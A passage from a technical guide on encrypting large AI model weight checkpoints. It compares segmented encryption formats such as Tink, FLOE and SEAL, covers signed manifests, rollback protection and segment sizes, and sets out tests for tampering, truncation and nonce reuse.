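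| Needed to check one segment against the snapshot | Not possible | 560 KiB | Every tag in the file |

With SEAL-attachment, a program reads the 512 KiB of heads once and checks them against the snapshot. For each epoch it needs, it reads 48 KiB of leaves, checks them against that epoch's head, and compares each segment's hash and tag with its leaf. The 128 MiB matrix from the earlier example would span 2,049 segments in three epochs. Checking it against the snapshot would mean reading 656 KiB of metadata, or about 0.5% more data.

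Sullivan designed this configuration for files of up to about 128 GiB, where all the heads fit in 64 KiB. It still works for a single 1 TiB file, but the first check reads more than 64 KiB. If the file were split into 64 GiB shards, each shard would have only 32 KiB of heads.

### Attackers who have the key

A snapshot adds little protection to a write-once file if the attacker doesn't have the key, because the tags and the final flag already detect changes within the file. It is more useful when many machines hold the key, because every server that can decrypt the weights can also encrypt altered weights with valid tags. Without a snapshot, an intruder on one server who can write to the shared storage could replace the file with an altered one that all the other servers would accept.

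A signed snapshot prevents this if the servers don't have the signing key. The intruder would have to find different segments that produce the same snapshot. Sullivan sets three conditions:

- Something outside SEAL, such as a digital signature, must authenticate the snapshot.
- The snapshot must cover a hash of each segment's ciphertext as well as its tag.
- The snapshot must hash the segments in order instead of combining them with XOR.

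SEAL-attachment meets the second and third conditions, so a company only has to add the signature. SEAL-editable doesn't meet them, because someone with the key can search for other segments whose results XOR to the same value. The search gets easier as the file grows. For 2²⁴ segments, Sullivan's formula suggests roughly 2¹⁰ operations per segment, or 2³⁴ in total, which is easily feasible. A signature over a SEAL-editable snapshot would therefore give little protection against a compromised server.

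### Restoring a whole old file

If an attacker restores a complete old file along with its old snapshot, checking the snapshot won't reveal it. Sullivan leaves this problem to the application.

For a write-once file, a version number in the label works as it does in Tink, because the commitment check fails if the reader expects a different version. SEAL doesn't store the label in the file, so the reader can't accidentally copy it from a file supplied by an attacker.

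This doesn't work for rewritable files. The commitment fixes the label when the company creates the file, so the version number in the label can't increase with each change. The application needs a separate version number or counter, authenticated together with the snapshot.

It also helps to give each version its own key and destroy the old keys, so that nobody can load an old version. The company can't go back to an old version either, though, and it has to be sure that no server has kept a copy of the key.

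### Sixteen shards

If the checkpoint is split into 16 shards of 64 GiB, a program reads a matrix in the same way once it knows which shard contains the matrix. In Tink's format with 1 MiB segments, each shard has 65,538 segments, and the last one takes up 72 bytes, so checking the ends of all 16 shards requires fetching 1,152 bytes.

But shards bring back at a larger scale the problems that segmented encryption solves within a file. An attacker can swap two shards, replace one with an older version, or leave one out. Each shard's label should therefore contain:

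- the model's name and version
- a random identifier for this encryption of the checkpoint, the same for all 16 shards
- the shard's number and the total number of shards

Each field in the label needs a fixed length or a length prefix, so that different labels never encode to the same bytes. A reader that supplies the label for the shard it wants will then reject any other shard or version.

The reader still has to learn the identifier and version from somewhere. It also needs the index file that lists which shard holds each tensor, and an attacker could edit that file if nothing authenticates it. A signed manifest can solve both problems. This is a small file that describes the whole checkpoint. It should contain the shared parts of the label, a hash of the index file, and the following details for each shard:

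- its file name
- its exact encrypted length
- a value that identifies this particular encryption of the shard

That value can be the 40-byte header in Tink, because the header's random salt is different each time someone encrypts the shard. It can be the file header in FLOE and the snapshot in SEAL-attachment. The lengths and Tink headers of all 16 shards take 768 bytes if each length takes 8 bytes.

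The identifying value matters if a job crashes, restarts and encrypts shard 3 again under the same label. Both copies of the shard are valid, but only one matches the manifest. An ordinary hash of the encrypted shard would also distinguish them, but a program would have to read all 64 GiB to check it, even if it needed only part of the shard.

A program that needs one matrix would then work as follows:

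1. Check the manifest's signature and make sure its version is current.
2. Fetch the index file, compare its hash with the manifest and find the right shard.
3. Compare the shard's length and identifying value with the manifest.
4. Read the matrix as before, starting with the shard's safetensors header.

The program takes the shard's length from the manifest instead of the storage service, so an attacker can't mislead it about where the shard should end. The program can still fetch the last segment first to confirm that it is there.

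Signing the manifest is better than authenticating it with a tag under the servers' shared key, because any server with that key could forge a manifest. Even then, a compromised server could alter Tink or FLOE segments without changing the header. Only an identifying value that covers the content, such as the snapshot in SEAL-attachment, prevents this.

An old manifest still has a valid signature, so an attacker could restore it along with its 16 old shards. To detect this, the reader needs the current version number from a source that the attacker can't change, such as the configuration that the company installs on each server. A server could also store the highest version number it has received and reject anything lower, but a newly installed server has no stored number to compare against.

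This number should belong to the manifest, not the model. If version 12 of the model has a fault, a company can return to version 11 by signing a new manifest that has a higher number and lists the old shards. Servers will accept this change without becoming open to other rollbacks.

### Encrypted formats made for model weights

Tink, FLOE and SEAL treat a checkpoint as a sequence of bytes. A format designed for weights can encrypt each tensor separately. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an extension of safetensors that does this and also stores, in the same file, rules about who may use the model. It is meant to let companies distribute private models without changing the rest of their software.

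The developers tested the format with vLLM, a program for running language models. Without encryption, the format was about as fast as ordinary safetensors. Encryption made saving and loading moderately slower.

Encrypting each tensor separately makes it simple to load a whole tensor, because the program doesn't have to fetch parts of neighbouring tensors or trim the result. But if one tag covers a whole 128 MiB matrix, a program that needs only 16 MiB of it for one GPU must still check all 128 MiB first. A format can avoid this by dividing large tensors into segments, but it then needs segment numbers and a final flag within each tensor.

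A separate tag also doesn't tie a tensor to its place in the model, so an attacker could swap tensors of the same shape or restore old ones, as with separately encrypted chunks. To prevent this, a format has to bind each tensor to its name, its file and the model version. It can include these values in the tensor's associated data or use them to derive the tensor's key. A signed header that lists every tensor's tag also works if the loader checks each tag against the list.

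Anyone considering *CryptoTensors* or a similar format should check which of these it does. Tensor encryption and access rules keep unauthorized people from reading the weights, but they don't by themselves guarantee that an authorized loader gets the right tensors from the right version.

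## Choosing a segment size and a format, and testing the result

Segment size determines how much storage the tags use, how much memory each worker needs, how much extra data a small read fetches and how many encryptions a checkpoint requires. The table shows these values for the 1 TiB checkpoint. The memory row assumes 64 workers, each holding one segment that it is decrypting and another that it is fetching. The last row is for reading a 16 KiB tensor at an arbitrary position in the file.

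| | 4 KiB | 64 KiB | 1 MiB | 16 MiB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryptions | 2²⁸ | 2²⁴ | 2²⁰ | 2¹⁶ |
| Storage for 16-byte tags | 4 GiB | 256 MiB | 16 MiB | 1 MiB |
| Memory for 64 workers | 512 KiB | 8 MiB | 128 MiB | 2 GiB |
| Average read for a 16 KiB tensor | 20 KiB | 80 KiB | 1,040 KiB | 16,400 KiB |

Storage overhead is rarely a reason to avoid small segments. Even with 4 KiB segments, the tags add only 0.4% to the file. FLOE adds 0.8% because it stores 32 extra bytes per segment.

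Segment size matters more for small reads than for large ones. On average, a read fetches about one segment of extra data, whatever the size of the tensor. With 1 MiB segments, the extra data is less than 1% of the size of a 128 MiB matrix but 64 times the size of a 16 KiB vector. A model's embedding table holds one row of numbers for each word or part of a word. A research tool that looks up 1,000 scattered rows of 16 KiB each would fetch about 20 MB with 4 KiB segments, 82 MB with 64 KiB segments and 1.06 GB with 1 MiB segments.

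Very large segments have the same problem as a single tag over a whole file, because a worker can't release any data from a segment until it has checked the entire segment. FLOE allows segments of almost 4 GiB. At that size, 64 workers with two buffers each would need about 512 GiB of memory.

A segment size of 1 MiB is a good choice for most weight files. Larger segments would save at most 16 MiB of tags. A program that makes many small reads would do better with 64 KiB segments.

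A format's segment layout can also make partial reads easier. Sullivan gives SEAL a "split" layout, which keeps the tags in a separate stream. The ciphertext for byte x of the weights is then at byte x of the data stream, so a loader can use safetensors offsets without the arithmetic that Tink and FLOE require.

### How segment size affects speed

Fábrega and colleagues measured FLOE on a MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip, using a C++ program built on OpenSSL. After a half-second warm-up, they encrypted a 1 GB message five times and took the median speed. They tried segments of 4 KB, 32 KB, 256 KB and 1 MB, and changed the key at intervals ranging from every segment to every 2²⁵ segments.

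Using a new key for every segment was noticeably slower at all four segment sizes. With 4 KB segments, encrypting 1 GB of data this way requires 262,144 key derivations. Changing the key every 32 segments reduces that to 8,192, and encrypting the data then takes far longer than deriving the keys. Small segments were also slower, which the researchers attribute mainly to generating more random nonces. They published the speeds only as a graph and did not measure plain AES-GCM.

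Their formula for the computation required shows why larger segments soon stop helping. Each 16-byte block takes one AES operation and one GHASH multiplication. Each segment adds one AES operation, two multiplications and a random nonce. The extra multiplications add about 0.8% to a 4 KiB segment, which has 256 blocks, and only 0.003% to a 1 MiB segment.

The *fast-floe* developers compared FLOE with plain AES-256-GCM on a desktop processor (AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X) and a laptop chip (Apple's M3), using four cryptography libraries. With 1 MiB segments, FLOE was within about 1% of plain AES-GCM's speed on the M3. On the AMD chip, it was within about 5% for three of the libraries and about 12% slower for the fourth. With 4 KiB segments, it was 3–15% slower on the M3 and 5–45% slower on the AMD chip.

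The table converts some of these speeds into the time needed to decrypt 1 TiB. The figures appear to be for a single thread.

| Chip and library | Segments | Method | GiB per second | Time for 1 TiB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD, aws-lc-rs | 1 MiB | In place | 22.25 | 46 s |
| AMD, aws-lc-rs | 1 MiB | Into a separate buffer | 12.05 | 85 s |
| AMD, aws-lc-rs | 1 MiB | Random-access reader | 9.48 | 108 s |
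| AMD, aws-lc-rs | 4 KiB | In place | 11.31 | 91 s |
| AMD, RustCrypto | 1 MiB | In place | 4.94 | 207 s |
| M3, aws-lc-rs | 1 MiB | In place | 8.76 | 117 s |

On the AMD chip, the choice of library changes the speed by a factor of 4.5. Writing the plaintext to a separate buffer instead of overwriting the ciphertext slows decryption almost as much as reducing the segments from 1 MiB to 4 KiB. A team with a slow loader should therefore look at its library and memory copies before changing the file format.

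### When storage or the network is the bottleneck

Server processors usually run at lower clock speeds than the AMD desktop chip, which can reach 5.7 GHz. If decryption speed scales with clock speed, a server core of the same design running at 3.5 GHz would decrypt about 14 GiB per second in place. Memory copies and older processors would reduce that speed, so 10 GB per second per core is a reasonable, though unmeasured, figure for planning.

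At that rate, one core decrypts the 1 TiB checkpoint in 110 seconds, 8 cores take 14 seconds and 16 cores take 7 seconds. Each core can work on its own range of segments. Memory bandwidth eventually limits the gain from adding cores. A server with twelve channels of DDR5-6000 memory can move at most 576 GB per second, and decryption both reads and writes every byte, so the server can't decrypt more than about 290 GB per second.

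The data usually arrives more slowly than that. The table shows how long various sources take to deliver the checkpoint and how many cores are needed to keep up with each one.

| Source | GB per second | Time for 1 TiB | Cores needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Gb/s network | 1.25 | 15 min | 1 |
| 100 Gb/s network | 12.5 | 88 s | 2 |
| One fast PCIe 5.0 SSD | 14 | 79 s | 2 |
| 400 Gb/s network | 50 | 22 s | 5 |
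| Eight fast PCIe 5.0 SSDs | 112 | 10 s | 12 |

These are peak speeds, so real transfers will take longer. Decryption should therefore add little to the loading time if the loader has enough cores and decrypts some segments while it fetches others. Decryption becomes the bottleneck if a single thread does all the work, or if the encrypted file is already in memory.

### Seven formats compared

The table compares Tink's AES-GCM format, FLOE and SEAL with four other options:

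- age is a file encryption tool designed by Filippo Valsorda and Ben Cartwright-Cox. It encrypts 64 KiB segments with ChaCha20-Poly1305 and a STREAM-like nonce.
- secretstream is libsodium's interface for encrypting a sequence of messages.
- The AWS Encryption SDK divides data into frames, its name for segments.
- The Amazon S3 Encryption Client encrypts each object as a single AES-GCM message.

| Format | Largest file | Segment size | Authenticated random access | Truncation detection | Commitment | FIPS 140-3 | Maturity |
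| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tink | 4 PiB with 1 MiB segments | 4 KiB, 1 MiB or custom | Yes | Final flag | No | Nonces don't fit the rules | In production |
| FLOE | 1 EiB with 1 MiB segments | 64 bytes to 4 GiB | Yes | Final flag | Key, file nonce and label | Designed for it | New, few libraries |
| SEAL | 2⁶³ segments | 16 or 64 KiB | Yes | Final flag, optional snapshot | Key, settings and label | Unclear | Internet-Draft |
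| age | No practical limit | 64 KiB | Yes | Final flag | File key | No | Stable since 2021 |
| secretstream | No practical limit | Set by the program | No | Final tag | No | No | Stable since 2017 |
| AWS Encryption SDK | 16 TiB with 4 KiB frames | 4 KiB by default, up to 4 GiB | Not in the libraries | Final frame | Key, by default | Unclear | In production |
| S3 Encryption Client | 2³⁶ − 32 bytes | None | No | Tag over the whole object | Newer versions | Depends on version and module | In production |

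Tink is the best default for a company that holds its own keys and wants to read individual tensors. It has a published proof and a long record of use, and it uses the file label when deriving the key. Language support may be an obstacle, because Tink's Java and C++ libraries offer random access but its Python and Go interfaces read a file only from start to end. Many weight loaders are written in Python and would need a wrapper around the C++ library.

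FLOE is the better choice for a company that needs FIPS compliance or wants commitment with AES-GCM. The company will have to take more responsibility for the software, because Snowflake intends its reference code for teaching and hopes others will produce production-ready packages.

SEAL is worth considering if many servers hold the key and a signed snapshot has to protect the weights against a compromised server. It is not ready for files that a company must be able to read in ten years. Sullivan's main draft expires on 24 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The companion draft leaves some details of the file layout to each application, so two programs with the same SEAL configuration can produce incompatible files.

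*SAFE* (Sullivan, 2026) proposes a complete file format based on the same framework, with AES-256-GCM and 64 KiB segments by default. A file can be encrypted for several recipients, and can require both a passphrase and a private key to open. The default "armored" encoding is meant for text. It is probably Base64, which would add about 366 GB to the 1 TiB checkpoint, so a program should select the binary encoding. The May 2026 draft was due to expire in November.

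age is convenient for sending a checkpoint to another organization, because the sender needs only the recipient's public key. The same feature creates a risk, as anyone who knows that key can produce a valid encrypted file. An attacker could replace the whole checkpoint with a different model, so the sender should also sign a manifest. age has no associated data, so the manifest must also identify the version.

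secretstream suits a program that already uses libsodium and reads files from start to end. It adds 17 bytes to each message, or 17 MiB to the checkpoint with 1 MiB messages. Each message changes the state needed for the next, so a reader can't jump to one tensor. The library marks the last message with a final tag, but the program has to check that this tag arrived.

The AWS Encryption SDK makes sense for a company that manages its keys in AWS KMS. According to AWS, the SDK's default settings add a commitment value computed from the data key. They also put a digital signature at the end of the file, which a program that streams the plaintext must check before relying on the data. Each frame carries 32 bytes of overhead, so the default 4 KiB frames would add 8 GiB to the checkpoint, while 1 MiB frames would add 32 MiB. The SDK stores the file's label, called the encryption context, in the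 header. A reader must compare this label with the expected version rather than accept whatever the file contains.

The S3 Encryption Client is the simplest option if each shard fits in one AES-GCM message, as Kimi K3's do, and programs always read shards whole. The client can fetch part of an object, but it can't authenticate that part. In late 2025, AWS added key commitment in new major versions after finding that an attacker might be able to substitute a different data key when the client stores the encrypted key in a separate file.

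### Known answers and file sizes

A team should test the whole loader, not just the encryption library, starting with the tests that are easiest to run. Every test needs a test key and a control, which is an unaltered file that the same program accepts. Without a control, a loader that rejects every file would pass all the tampering tests.

The first tests are known-answer tests, which use published inputs and their correct outputs. They catch errors that a round trip misses, such as a wrapped counter. The test suite for Jelić's *floe-rs* includes files from the Rust, Go, C++ and Java implementations, with segments of 64 bytes, 4 KiB and 1 MiB. It also includes one file whose last segment is full and another whose last segment is empty. A FLOE reader must accept both, because a program encrypting data of unknown length may fill a segment before it detects the end of the data.

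Jelić's suite does not yet test changing keys between epochs. With the smallest segments, a small file is enough for this test. A 64-byte FLOE segment holds 32 bytes of plaintext, so an epoch of 2²⁰ segments holds 32 MiB, and a 34 MB file reaches the second epoch. With 1 MiB segments, the file would have to be about 1 TiB. Another FLOE implementation should be able to decrypt the encrypted file.

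The next tests use file lengths at which software often fails: zero bytes, one byte, one byte less than a full segment, exactly one segment, and one byte more than a segment. Files just over 2 GiB and 4 GiB can expose overflows in 32-bit integers. The test should then read every tensor by random access and compare it with the original, to catch mistakes in the offsets.

The AES-GCM limit needs three files:

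| Length in bytes | Format with one message per file | Segmented format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2³⁶ − 33 | Accept | Accept |
| 2³⁶ − 32 | Accept | Accept |
| 2³⁶ − 31 | Refuse to encrypt | Accept |

A segmented format should handle all three in the same way, since it never encrypts the whole file as one message. For a single-message format, the refusal must leave no partial file that another program could mistake for a complete one. Testers should calculate the limit themselves, because AWS misstates it as 2³² − 2 bytes, which is about 4 GiB. The limit is 2³² − 2 blocks, or the 68.72 GB that AWS correctly gives in brackets.

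Encrypting a file of zeros makes a repeated keystream easy to see, because XORing the keystream with zeros leaves it unchanged as the ciphertext. If faulty software encrypts more than 64 GiB of zeros as one message, the 16 bytes of ciphertext at byte offset 2³⁶ will be identical to the first 16 bytes.

The same method works for segments. The tester encrypts a file of zeros, collects the first 16 bytes of ciphertext from each segment and looks for duplicates. For 1 TiB in 1 MiB segments, the tester compares only 16 MiB of data. With AES-GCM, two segments under one key match only if they have the same nonce, and a match between different keys is extremely unlikely. A duplicate therefore almost certainly means that the program repeated both key and nonce.

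### Tampering tests and their expected errors

Each attack on separately encrypted chunks should have an automated test. FLOE is a useful example because Fábrega and colleagues define nine distinct errors for it. The table applies them to a six-segment file, using two errors from *fast-floe* for problems at the end of a stream.

| Change to the file | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Supply the label of another version | Invalid file header |
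| Shorten the file header | Wrong header length |
| Flip one bit of a weight | Decryption failure in that segment |
| Swap, delete or repeat a middle segment | Decryption failure where the order first changes |
| Insert a segment from another file or version | Decryption failure in that segment |
| Cut the file after segment 4 | Random access: invalid final-segment header. Streaming: missing final segment |
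| Make the same cut and mark segment 4 as final | Decryption failure in segment 4 |
| Cut the file in the middle of a segment | Wrong segment length or header |
| Add bytes after the final segment | Error for trailing data |
| Restore a whole old file that has a different label | Invalid file header |
| Restore a whole old file that has the same label | FLOE accepts it, so the manifest check must fail |

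The paper's definition of one of these errors mistakenly leaves the 4-byte prefix out of the length stored with the final segment, though FLOE's pseudocode includes it. A developer who followed the definition would reject every valid file, which is another reason to run the known-answer tests first.

Sullivan distinguishes three errors for SEAL: a commitment mismatch, a failed segment and a snapshot mismatch. The draft recommends reporting them separately in local logs but returning a single general error to untrusted callers. Other libraries report fewer kinds of error. If a library reports only one, the test can check where decryption stopped.

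The truncation test must cover every way of reading the file. The random-access reader in *fast-floe* checks the header and the last segment when it opens a file, so it should reject a shortened file immediately. Jelić warns that the equivalent interface in *floe-rs* doesn't directly protect against truncation. A loader built on it needs its own check of the last segment, and the test should fail if someone removes that check.

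Sharded checkpoints need the same tests on whole files. The tester swaps shards 3 and 7, leaves one out, replaces one with an older version, edits the index file, and restores an old manifest together with its shards. The loader should reject each of these changes before it runs the model.

### Interrupted uploads and resumed writes

A program uploads a large object to S3 in parts, and the object becomes visible only when the program completes the upload. S3 allows at most 10,000 parts, and the example checkpoint needs 8,193 if each part contains 128 Tink segments of 1 MiB. The tester stops the program after the first part, partway through another, and after the last part but before completion. Each time, readers should find either the previous version or nothing. On an ordinary disk, a program can get the same result by writing to a temporary file and renaming it at the end.

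Cleanup code can turn an interrupted write into a file that looks complete. In many encryption interfaces, closing the writer writes the final segment. If reading the source fails halfway through and an error handler closes the writer, the program creates a valid encrypted file that contains only half the weights. Its tags and final flag are correct, so no reader can detect the problem from the encrypted file alone. A test for this can make the source return an error halfway through and check that the program does not produce a file that looks complete. The writer in *fast-floe* avoids this problem by requiring an explicit call to finish.

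The program should keep each part's encrypted bytes until S3 confirms receipt, and resend those same bytes if the upload fails. Encrypting the part again is unsafe if the weights have changed since the first attempt.

The test for resumed writes deliberately changes the data:

1. Encrypt a checkpoint and stop the program after 600,000 segments.
2. Keep a copy of the unfinished output.
3. Change some of the weights and restart the job.
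4. Compare the two file headers.

The headers must contain different salts or, in FLOE, different file nonces. If these values match, the program has continued the old file with new data. Repeating the test with files of zeros and searching both outputs together for duplicate blocks shows whether the program also repeated a keystream.

Starting again with a new salt is the safest policy. It takes little computing time, but uploading the whole checkpoint again takes at least 15 minutes over a 10 Gb/s network. If the checkpoint is split into shards, the job has to repeat only the unfinished 64 GiB shard, which takes about a minute.

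Cloned virtual machines can repeat even random salts. To check for this, the tester pauses a machine just before encryption starts, makes two copies and lets both continue with different weights. The headers of the two encrypted files should differ. Some formats mix a long-term private key into their random numbers to protect against a weak generator, but Sullivan points out that this doesn't help here. Two copies with the same generator state and private key produce the same values. The operating system or the program has to reseed the generator after cloning.

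### Parallel encryption

The tester encrypts one checkpoint with 1, 2 and 16 workers, then decrypts all three files with a separate, sequential program. The plaintexts must be identical. If the test also fixes Tink's salt and nonce prefix, the encrypted files should match byte for byte. FLOE files will differ because each segment has a random nonce.

The test should include worker failures, because schedulers tend to go wrong when workers fail. The tester should pause a worker in the middle of a segment, give its work to another worker, and then let the first one continue. The tester should also submit the same segment twice with different weights. The program should refuse the second request or start a new file.

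The low-level interface in *fast-floe*, which supports parallel work, leaves four rules to the calling program:

- Process each position once.
- Produce exactly one final segment.
- Leave no gaps.
- Process nothing after the final segment.

A test version of the program can log every position it encrypts and the final flag, then check these rules at the end. For Tink, the log should also include an identifier for the derived key and the nonce, and the same identifier and nonce should never occur together twice. The identifier can be a hash of the derived test key, so that the log doesn't contain the key itself.

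### Keeping unverified bytes out of the loader

The last test replaces the part of the loader that receives weights with a recorder, which logs the position and a hash of every byte range it gets. The tester then flips a bit in the last byte of segment 500 and loads the file in order. The recorder should receive segments 0 to 499 and nothing from segment 500. A program that releases plaintext while it decrypts will fail, because the recorder will already hold most of the damaged segment. The S3 Encryption Client should fail the same way with its streaming mode switched on.

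The output buffer needs a separate check, because a program that decrypts in place may leave unverified plaintext in memory when the tag check fails, even if the function returns an error. The tester can fill the buffer with a known pattern before decryption and inspect it after the failure. If it contains altered weights, the loader must erase the buffer or make sure that no other thread can read it. The risk is greater when a loader decrypts directly into memory shared with a GPU, since the GPU process might start reading before the check finishes.

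If a test damages only the final segment, the recorder will correctly receive all the earlier segments, but the loader must not report success, run the model or replace the previous version. *fast-floe* leaves the application to decide when to use the segments it receives, so a program that can't use any weights until the file is complete must hold them all back itself.

The file may also change while the loader is reading it. *fast-floe* requires the source to stay the same while its random-access reader is in use. To test for this problem, the tester opens a file, replaces it with another version and requests a tensor. A reader that keeps the first file's keys should report a failed tag check. If the loader reopens the file for each tensor, it may accept both versions and mix their weights. To prevent this, it should compare the header with the manifest every time it opens the file.

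Tests cover only the code paths that someone thought to try, so a reviewer should also find every call that decrypts data and trace where its output goes. OpenSSL, for example, returns plaintext from its update function before the program checks the tag in a separate final call. A loader should keep such calls inside one small function that returns either a verified segment or an error, so that reviewers have only one place to check.
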